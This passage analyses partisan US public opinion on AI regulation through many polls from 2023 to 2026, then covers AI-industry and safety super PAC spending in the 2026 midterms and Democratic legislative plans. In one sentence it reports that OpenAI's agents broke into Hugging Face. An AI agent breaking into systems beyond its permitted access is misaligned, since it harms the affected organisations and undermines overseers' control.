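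Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), ran another poll in April 2025. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran one in September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

Several of the polls came from groups that had taken a side in the argument. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which gave its 2024 results to TIME, campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. Demand Progress, whose November 2025 poll appeared in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. Building America's Future, which commissioned the poll reported in *Fabrizio Poll* (Reyner, 2025), took the other side of that dispute. Their figures may be accurate, but an advocacy group chooses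 the wording of its questions and can withhold unfavorable results.

| Date | Poll and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pew, in Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | 13 |
| June 2024 | AIPI, in TIME; 1,040 adults | Prefer a careful approach to being first | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| March 2025 | Pew, in Anderson and Bishop; 3,605 adults | Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 |
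| April 2025 | UMass, in Eichen and colleagues; national sample | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| April 2025 | UMass, in Eichen and colleagues; national sample | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| June 2025 | Pew, in Anderson and Bishop; 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| November 2025 | Demand Progress, in Common Dreams; 2,257 likely voters | Trust AI companies to give safety enough priority | 8% | 18% | 10 |
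| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center; 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| May 2026 | Fox News, in Balara; 1,002 registered voters | Put the public interest before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| June 2026 | Pew Research Center; 3,488 adults | Extremely or very important that the United States leads in AI | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center; 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
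| September 2026 | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times; U.S. adults | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | Support strict regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 |

### A comparison that looks like a trend

Between the April 2025 and October 2026 figures, support for strict regulation rises by 14 points among Democrats and 7 among Republicans, and the party gap grows from 12 points to 19. The AI incidents of summer 2026 may have alarmed voters in both parties, and Democrats more, but these two figures alone don't establish that.

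The figures can't show whether that is true, because two organisations put different questions to different samples. The choice of answers also affects the results. If 58% of people favour strict rules, 20% pick a neutral answer and 22% are opposed, a pollster who leaves out the neutral answer could find 68% support without anyone changing their mind, because the neutral group might split evenly. Pollsters also define Republicans and Democrats differently. Pew and Annenberg include independents who lean towards a party, but other pollsters may leave them out.

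Sampling error also makes the polls hard to compare. If each poll had interviewed 400 people from each party, sampling error could shift each party's figure by about five points, the gap between the parties by about seven, and the change in that gap from one poll to the next by nearly ten. The gap could therefore appear to grow by seven points through chance alone, even if both polls used the same wording.

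Annenberg's surveys allow a fairer comparison, because interviewers asked the same question twice and 1,241 people answered both times. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share saying that government had done too little rose by three points among Democrats and five among Republicans, narrowing the party gap from 24 points to 22. The overall increase was 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so opinion may not have changed.

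The same people changed their minds much more about data centres. Opposition to building one nearby rose 12 points among Democrats, to 69%, and 15 points among Republicans, to 54%. The second round of interviews ended on 19 July, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and before Trump's "hoax" post, so the results don't show how either event affected opinion.

### Whether AI is dangerous

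Pew has asked the same question about AI in daily life since 2021, when 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The share was larger among Republicans, and in 2023 it was still 13 points higher than among Democrats. By June 2025 it had risen to 51% among Democrats and fallen to 50% among Republicans. The parties were moving in opposite directions, so their similarity in 2025 may not last.

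Pew's question is so broad that someone who worries about fake videos and someone who worries about extinction would both choose "more concerned than excited". The UMass poll asked more specifically whether AI will threaten humanity's future, and the gap was still small, at 7 points. People who might not use the word extinction also worry about losing control of AI. In August 2025, 67% of Americans expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). A year later, AP-NORC found that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most people in each party.

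These answers show that many voters find the warnings plausible, but not how often voters think about them or whether they have in mind a particular way AI could cause a disaster. One of AP-NORC's respondents, a truck driver in Minnesota, talked about *The Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

The parties differ more over some everyday harms. In Annenberg's summer survey, they were only five points apart on whether AI's overall effect on the country would be negative, but the gap varied a lot by subject:

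| Expect a negative effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The gap is widest on the environment, which divided the parties long before AI did. That fits Jacobson and colleagues' argument that a new issue becomes partisan partly through the older policy field it gets attached to. Privacy and children's safety have no such history of dividing the parties, and Republican politicians have campaigned on both.

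A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their household, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Democrats attract more college graduates, whose office work AI may threaten first, according to the article. Part of the gap could therefore reflect people's jobs rather than which politicians they listen to.

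Republicans and Democrats differed by roughly 25 points on AP-NORC's question about the pace of AI, much more than on its question about threats to humanity. Answering "too fast" suggests that somebody should slow AI down, which is close to a policy position, and Trump was publicly rejecting a slowdown that month. A Republican can think AI is dangerous and still answer that the pace is about right because China is moving quickly too.

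### Whether government should act

Majorities of both parties want more regulation in nearly every poll that asks, although Republican majorities are smaller. The Annenberg question has one of the largest gaps between the parties in the share who say government has done "too little", partly because more Republicans think it has done about the right amount. In the summer of 2026, 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats gave that answer, while only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said government had done too much.

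Very few voters in either party thought AI was overregulated, the reason Trump gave for revoking Biden's order and challenging state laws. The parties differ mostly in how many of their voters want more rules and how many are content with the existing ones. Some of this difference may have little to do with AI, because the government being judged was Trump's, and Democrats who disapprove of him have a reason to say it has done too little about almost any issue.

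Democratic and Republican voters tend to give more similar answers when a question describes a particular rule or priority. In the 2026 AIPI poll reported in Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release. Such a review resembles the prior approval that Sam Altman called disastrous in 2025 and that Sacks mocked as a "DMV for AI". Support for licensing is probably lower, because AIPI campaigns for caution and "formal review" sounds milder than a licence that officials can refuse. Still, Republican voters seem less opposed to checks before release than the administration was.

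Eichen and colleagues expected Democrats and Republicans to divide over strict regulation, because the parties disagree about regulating business in general. They concluded instead that the two groups were "of one mind", and that party had no significant effect after they adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and ideology. This overstates the agreement, because twelve points is a real difference. Party and ideology also overlap heavily in the United States, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what separates the parties.

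Their broader point holds up against another poll. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), Demand Progress asked people what worried them more about regulating AI, and asked the same about regulating business in general. Democrats and Republicans differed by at most nine points on any answer about AI, but by 34 points or more on the two main answers about business. Demand Progress has a position to promote, but the same people answered both questions, so a slanted sample would not easily explain the contrast. In late 2025, voters had not yet divided by party over regulating AI as they had over regulating business in general.

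Academic research outside campaign polling has found similar results. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a policy matters to people by having them choose between pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random. Respondents chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first, and left–right ideology made little difference to their preferences. However, only 2,012 of the 14,239 respondents were American, and the ideology result combines seven countries, so it could mask a party gap in the United States.

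### Whom voters trust

Republican and Democratic voters differ more over whom they trust to regulate AI than over the rules themselves. Pew's March 2025 survey found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union, at 54%, compared with 33% of Republicans. Most voters in both parties distrusted China, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats.

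Republicans are more sceptical of regulation than Democrats but had more faith in the American regulator, probably because many people were judging Trump, who had been back in office for two months. An identical survey under a Democratic president might well reverse the result. International cooperation also divides voters by party. In Fox's May 2026 poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone, although both parties strongly preferred protecting the public to promoting innovation.

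Neither party's voters have much faith in technology companies. Demand Progress found that 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Yet when Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. The top three answers are too close for their order to mean much. The two polls are still hard to reconcile, though some people may think that only the industry understands the technology, even if they expect it to put profit before safety.

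Republican and Democratic voters also differ little on which level of government should regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted Washington to lead, while 15% of each party chose the states. The rest were unsure. The poll for Building America's Future likewise found that a single national standard led by double digits among both Trump and Harris voters. The Republican governors who fought the moratorium on state laws in 2025 made a constitutional argument that many Republicans value, but their party's voters do not prefer state regulators.

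The widest gap appears when a pollster names two politicians, as in Annenberg's comparison of Harris and Trump. AI had the smallest gap of the eight subjects, but the full results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center make that less remarkable:

| Subject | Party gap in saying Harris would have done better (points) |
|---|---|
| Helping middle-class families | 79 |
| Health care | 76 |
| Immigration | 76 |
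| Inflation | 76 |
| The economy | 75 |
| Venezuela | 74 |
| Prescription drug costs | 66 |
| Regulating AI | 65 |

AI is only one point behind the cost of prescription drugs, a familiar issue on which both parties promise much the same thing. A better sign that AI is unsettled as a partisan issue is that 22% of both Democrats and Republicans thought Harris and Trump would have done about equally well on it, compared with only 7% and 6% on immigration. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release on the survey, Matthew Levendusky, who works at the center, described concern about AI as bipartisan and said the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". His theory of partisan sorting predicts that voters adopt their leaders' positions.

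Many voters trust neither party on AI. AP-NORC found that about four in ten trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten chose neither. An NBC News poll from March 2026 found that 33% of registered voters thought neither party was good on AI and another 24% saw little difference, according to The Washington Times (2026).

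A party's voters can look united or doubtful on AI depending on whether the pollster encourages them to say "neither". When Fox News asked voters in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 97% picked one, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. Trump's own position was weaker. In September, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, although some of them would disapprove of his handling of any issue.

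### Whether falling behind China is worse

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 20 points more than Democrats. Yet only 30% of Republicans thought China was more advanced in AI, compared with 43% of Democrats, so a belief that the United States is behind does not explain why Republicans care more about leading.

Views differed more by age than by party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% thought leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The argument for racing China may therefore appeal most to older Republicans, who vote in large numbers.

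But wanting to lead is different from accepting more danger in order to lead. Several pollsters made people choose, and they got very different results:

- **AIPI, June 2024.** Three-quarters of each party preferred a careful, controlled approach to moving as fast as possible to be first.
- **Fox News, December 2025.** Eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development to manage risks, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Democrats were more cautious, but there were majorities for care in every group.
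- **RMG Research, March 2026.** Voters thought light regulation a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead, by 43% to 33%, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). Republicans chose light regulation as the bigger risk slightly more often than Democrats, by 48% to 42%.
- **POLITICO, September 2026.** Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise the lead.

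Differences in wording explain the results in this list at least as well as the idea that fear of China gradually overcame caution. AIPI described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who worried mainly about China had a good reason to pick it. Fox contrasted managing risks with staying ahead, without saying that caution would make America lose its lead. POLITICO stated that possible consequence in its question, and opinion divided.

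Hearing about the drawbacks of caution does not always change people's answers, though. RMG also warned respondents that strict rules might let China become the world leader, and they still leaned towards regulation. Nearly a quarter were unsure, and the six-point difference between the parties could be chance in a sample of 1,000 voters. The poll is weak evidence that Republicans favour regulation more than Democrats do, but it is some evidence against the idea that mentioning China automatically pushes Republican voters away from regulation.

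Change Research's polls are consistent with modest Republican resistance. In March 2025, it found majorities in every party for stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. When it asked in April 2026 about regulation that might cede the lead to China, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, but its summary did not report a Republican majority. The difference could be due to wording, since the first question referred to global competition and the second named China.

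America's New Majority Project (2024), which is aligned with Republicans, tested a more forceful version by making the race argument to respondents before asking whether rapid development or Chinese leadership was the greater risk. This is a good test of whether the argument can persuade people, but a poor measure of what they already thought. Before hearing the argument, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and hearing it weakened that support.

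Republican voters are more likely than Democratic voters to support AI restrictions aimed at China. In AIPI's 2024 poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. The question covered models but not chips, on which there was no comparable poll until November 2026. Still, the result shows that Republican voters, like Republican members of Congress, do not oppose all AI restrictions.

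### Whether voters follow their leaders

If voters take their views of AI from politicians, their opinions should have diverged after Trump embraced the industry. Attitudes to the companies show some sign of this. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. In 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

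Republicans and Democrats were only one point apart on Anthropic, which ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Trump's advisers had accused Anthropic of fearmongering, and the administration was furious when the company kept safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The small gap suggests that Republican voters did not simply follow those cues.

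Party cues could still have mattered. Republicans had warmed to most AI companies, so the attacks on Anthropic might explain why it lacked a Republican advantage. Or most people may never have heard about the quarrel. The reputation scores are consistent with both explanations. Researchers could help separate them by also asking respondents what they knew about each company.

Since April 2024, the daily survey in *Support for AI Development* has recruited 11 new people a day through an online platform and asked how much they support further AI development, on a scale from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30 days to May 2026. Overall support peaked around April 2025 and then began to fall by almost a point a year.

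Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024, before Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, which suggests that winning the election mattered more than any particular AI policy. But overall support fell while the president was promoting AI, so his endorsement can't have been the main influence on the public as a whole. The sample isn't fully representative, and 11 respondents a day are too few to link a change to a single event.

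Voters may also already hold beliefs about AI that party leaders can build on. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how AI would affect jobs, prices and product quality. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their answers. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs lined up with existing party preferences, and the researchers warned that politicians could exploit the division. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether people's party shaped their beliefs or the other way round.

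Annenberg's repeat interviews give a rough idea of how firm such opinions are. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's future effect on the country, given four months apart, was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. That leaves room for persuasion and fits John Zaller's view that people often form an opinion when a pollster asks. But the correlation was almost the same, at 0.66, for a question about behaviour, how often people used AI, so some of the inconsistency may come from imprecise answers or real changes in people's lives rather than weak opinions.

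Researchers could test party cues directly and fairly simply by describing the same AI testing bill to everyone, then telling one random group that Trump opposes it, another that Hakeem Jeffries supports it, and a third nothing about either man. If Republican support fell only in the first group, Trump's opposition would be the cause. None of the studies above did this. The earlier foreign-policy experiment varied which party delivered a message about China, and the choice of party made little difference. But support for a tough line on China was already common in both parties, while Trump and the Democrats had come into conflict over safety rules for AI companies.

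A month after Trump's "hoax" post, 61% of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that they supported strict regulation, so most of the party's voters had clearly not adopted his view that new rules were unnecessary. Nobody seems to have asked the same people about AI risk just before and just after the post. Without a matching poll from August, it is impossible to say whether he had persuaded any Republicans.

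## The 2026 elections and the plans for the next Congress

Two rival networks of political groups spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections to influence who would write American AI law. One wanted light federal rules and the other strict ones. Both worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support.

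### Two networks with money from the AI industry

Leading the Future, a political network that favours light AI rules, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used to punish opponents and support friends in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, although its main committee's federal filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

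Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Public First Action, which is part of Public First, had raised $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026).

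| Network | What it wants | Spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal standard | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The count also predates the result in Mississippi, where Cindy Hyde-Smith, the Republican senator Leading the Future backed, lost.

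Two smaller groups joined them. Meta set up a super PAC, partly to oppose state AI laws, and Guardrails Alliance started in June 2026 to oppose industry-backed candidates. Even together, the AI groups were far from the largest spenders. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### Alex Bores's primary in New York

The most expensive contest over AI was between Democrats. Alex Bores, who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent over $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. On 23 June he lost the primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, 39% to 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026).

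The industry's spending may explain why Bores lost, since the margin was only four points. But his allies in the AI dispute outspent Think Big by almost two to one, and Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him, as did Governor Kathy Hochul, who had signed Bores's AI bill six months earlier. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Much of the campaign was about Israel, on which the leading candidates mostly agreed. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* put total super PAC spending at $27 million. The three sums above come to $33 million, so at least one of these figures is probably incomplete or covers a different period.

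Leading the Future won, but its attacks made Bores much better known as an advocate of regulation, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

### Whether the money followed party lines

Leading the Future and Public First each supported candidates in both parties. According to filings that Scripps News reviewed in the summer, Leading the Future had put money into 36 House and Senate races. Its first advertisement supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican. The advertisement described him as a "Trump conservative" who would promote American technology in the race with China, and it did not mention AI. The group also spent nearly $600,000 to support Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who wanted federal legislation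 to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee survive a primary challenge from the left. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Guardrails Alliance campaigned against a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, and a Republican, Aaron Flint of Montana, and both lost.

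Most of this spending went to primaries, where it could affect what kind of Democrat or Republican a party nominated but not which party won the seat. The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, as summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

Leading the Future's riskiest spending in the general elections mostly supported Republicans. In September it announced a $2 million campaign for Republican Senate candidates in states such as Louisiana, Mississippi and South Carolina, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported that American Mission and a closely linked group, Building the Future, then spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the South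 Carolina senator whom Trump had handpicked for the race. Graham lost, as did several Republicans backed by Public First, which had more success with Democrats.

The industry's political networks sought allies in both parties, but some of their largest donors favored Republicans in their own giving. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. These totals probably include their gifts to Leading the Future.

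Leading the Future's spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids". The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then supported state AI regulation.

### Data centres, jobs and safety in the campaigns

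Voters heard much more about data centres than about dangerous models. People can see a data centre from the road, and they may blame it for their electricity bill. Opposing one also lets a candidate criticise technology companies without explaining how to test a frontier model.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom he had attacked for supporting tax breaks for data centre developers. Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that data centres were an "anchor" around Husted's neck. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him, said the pause existed "in name only" and promised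 a real one.

Trump made it harder for Republicans to change position by saying before the election that people who wanted "squalor" and "crime-infested areas" should go without data centres. Local voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data-centre construction, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In an August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults by the survey researchers who wrote the article, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their community.

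Opponents were asked to explain their position in their own words, and 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one who wanted the technology proven safe before companies deployed it on a massive scale. Concern about catastrophic risk may have motivated some of these answers, but it was clearly not the main complaint.

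Jobs were also part of the argument. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who once managed a Republican Senate campaign, thought data centres had come to represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Texas Senate race, proposed stronger export controls on chips and training for workers who might lose their jobs to AI.

A few candidates campaigned on the safety of AI systems themselves. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California with help from Public First. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law, won a House seat there after making his work on AI regulation central to his campaign, though the original law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning about extinction.

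In Michigan, Mike Rogers, the Republican who had said in September that AI development must slow down, lost to Abdul El-Sayed. The result does not suggest that taking the warnings seriously was enough to win. But El-Sayed wanted a technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, so voters were choosing between two candidates who favoured some restraint.

Competition with China may have been a weak slogan. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had failed to resonate in places where the party needed it. She was explaining a defeat, and the article contains no test of the message. But Jace Yarbrough, a Republican who won a House seat in Texas, still called it imperative to beat China on AI investment.

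### What the exit polls can and cannot show

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By late November they had 259 House seats and Republicans had 173, with three undecided, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Democrats also took nine Senate seats from Republicans, for a 56–44 majority, according to WFTV's *Democrat Mary Peltola wins US Senate race in Alaska* (2026).

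In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. MeriTalk reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans gave one of those two answers. About two-thirds of all voters thought AI would do more harm than good.

These are large numbers for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but they do not show that AI decided the result. Voters could call several things a major factor, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. The question also combined AI with data centres and did not cover what people wanted done about either. A Republican who wanted more data centres so that America could beat China could give the same answer as a Democrat who wanted to ban them.

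Voters can also call an issue important without changing their vote because of it. Many Democrats who named AI as crucial would have voted for a Democrat anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Many other factors favoured the Democrats. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted. People who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Abbott lost despite his late turn against data centres, and Ken Paxton lost the Senate race to Talarico despite a similar reversal. Voters may have doubted that either man meant it, or may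 simply have been voting against Republicans.

The August survey in TPM is the better evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. That gap alone is weak evidence, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. But the researchers still found a link between opposing a data centre and planning to vote Democratic after they adjusted for party, ideology and demographics.

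Even so, Democrats had been campaigning against data centres for about a year, and some voters who already preferred a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's view rather than chosen the candidate because of it. Data centres plausibly moved enough votes to matter in a close race, but there is much less reason to think that they, or fear of a catastrophe, produced a gain of 45 House seats.

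### What Democrats want to do first

Democrats have said they will make AI a priority when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but their plans range from audits to a complete halt. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the party's first priority should be to pause advanced AI development, regulate the industry and ban superintelligence. Greg Casar, who had proposed such a ban with Bernie Sanders in September, reposted this with "Yes!" In early December, Sanders called for treating AI development as a national emergency, and a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign for a halt, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

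Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had not endorsed either Chuck Schumer, the favourite, or Chris Van Hollen for Senate Democratic leader, and he used his position to ask both for a "day one plan" on AI. He proposed a select committee, as Ruben Gallego had in September, because several existing committees claim parts of the subject. His priorities included independent evaluation of AI systems and clear rules for holding companies accountable, according to Boston 25 News.

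Van Hollen supported the idea of a new committee. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Sanders, who will probably chair the committee on health and labour, did not immediately endorse it. Their caution is understandable, since a new committee could take work from theirs. A new committee could also settle the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that slowed the Senate in 2023, but only if it could write bills as well as hold hearings.

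Schumer's office said he was working with the incoming committee chairs on comprehensive legislation that would address risks to national security, workers and consumers while keeping America "at the forefront of innovation". That description could include almost every Democratic proposal except a pause. Schumer had started the closed forums of 2023, and Hickenlooper complained that people thought the party had done nothing since.

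The proposals with the most support are narrower. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ones:

- federal safety standards for AI systems
- continuous independent evaluation of frontier models
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- transparency rules for high-risk models
- a kill switch that lets certain companies stop their own systems

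Rutinel also wants an independent review before each major release and protection for employees who report problems. The review could be much stricter than the other proposals if a bad result would stop the release rather than only have to be published.

Democrats have not agreed on preemption. Wiener and Rutinel both wrote state laws that a federal ceiling could override, so they will probably prefer the floor that Lori Trahan has proposed. Panetta's emphasis on competitiveness is closer to Leading the Future's position, although he has also said the technology worries him.

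Owen Daniels of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told AP that Democrats might benefit from seeking common ground with the White House's March 2026 framework. But accepting the whole framework would mean giving up the state laws on frontier models in exchange for a light federal standard.

Ted Cruz thought it made "no sense" to take AI away from his Commerce Committee and the other committees. Although he had attacked Biden's order for putting safety before innovation, he said he hoped the two parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. That was consistent with the negotiations he had joined with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but he did not say what a law should require.

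### How many Republicans a law would need

After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He had a motive for stressing the obstacle, but most bills do need 60 votes there. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber to override him. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes in favour.

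| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
| Advance a bill in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The range for the House depends on the three undecided seats. The Senate figures depend on Alaska, where Mary Peltola led by about four points but Senator Dan Sullivan had not conceded by 18 November. Hanson (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate race* that candidates could seek a recount until 30 November and challenge the outcome in state court until 5 December. If a Republican won the seat after all, Democrats would need five Republicans to advance a bill and twelve to override a veto.

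Four Republican votes in the Senate look attainable. Josh Hawley has sponsored a bill on compulsory testing, John Kennedy has sponsored one on a kill switch, and Thune and Cruz have negotiated over a duty of care. But the four have supported different bills, and one that satisfied them all might lose the votes of Democrats such as Maria Cantwell, who would not trade state laws for a weak federal standard. Each Democratic vote lost would have to be made up with another Republican one.

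A pause would probably have this problem on a larger scale. Suppose 40 House Democrats and six Democratic senators opposed it. The House could still pass it with 219 votes, but supporters would need ten Republican senators to advance it. To override a veto, they would need 17 Republicans in the Senate and 71 in the House.

Overriding a Trump veto would be hard even with a united Democratic Party, because about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators would have to vote publicly against their own president. Chip limits have come closer to that level of support than any safety rule. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 with 369 votes, well above the 290 needed for an override. But a bill that has not become law when a Congress ends has to start again in the next one.

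The Senate's rules now obstruct Trump's plans too. A bill to block state AI rules would need votes from at least 16 Democrats even if all 44 Republicans supported it, and Democratic leaders would decide whether it reached the floor. The administration can no longer expect to pass such a bill without offering Democrats something in return, so both sides have a reason to bargain.

Shortly before the election, Trump said "I'll become Mr. Veto", according to NPR, but he added that at some point "we'll probably make deals". Congress and the president also have to agree on the 12 annual spending bills, and usually on a defence bill. Democrats could attach AI rules to one of these bills, as both parties tried with chip limits and preemption in 2025. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to block the rules.

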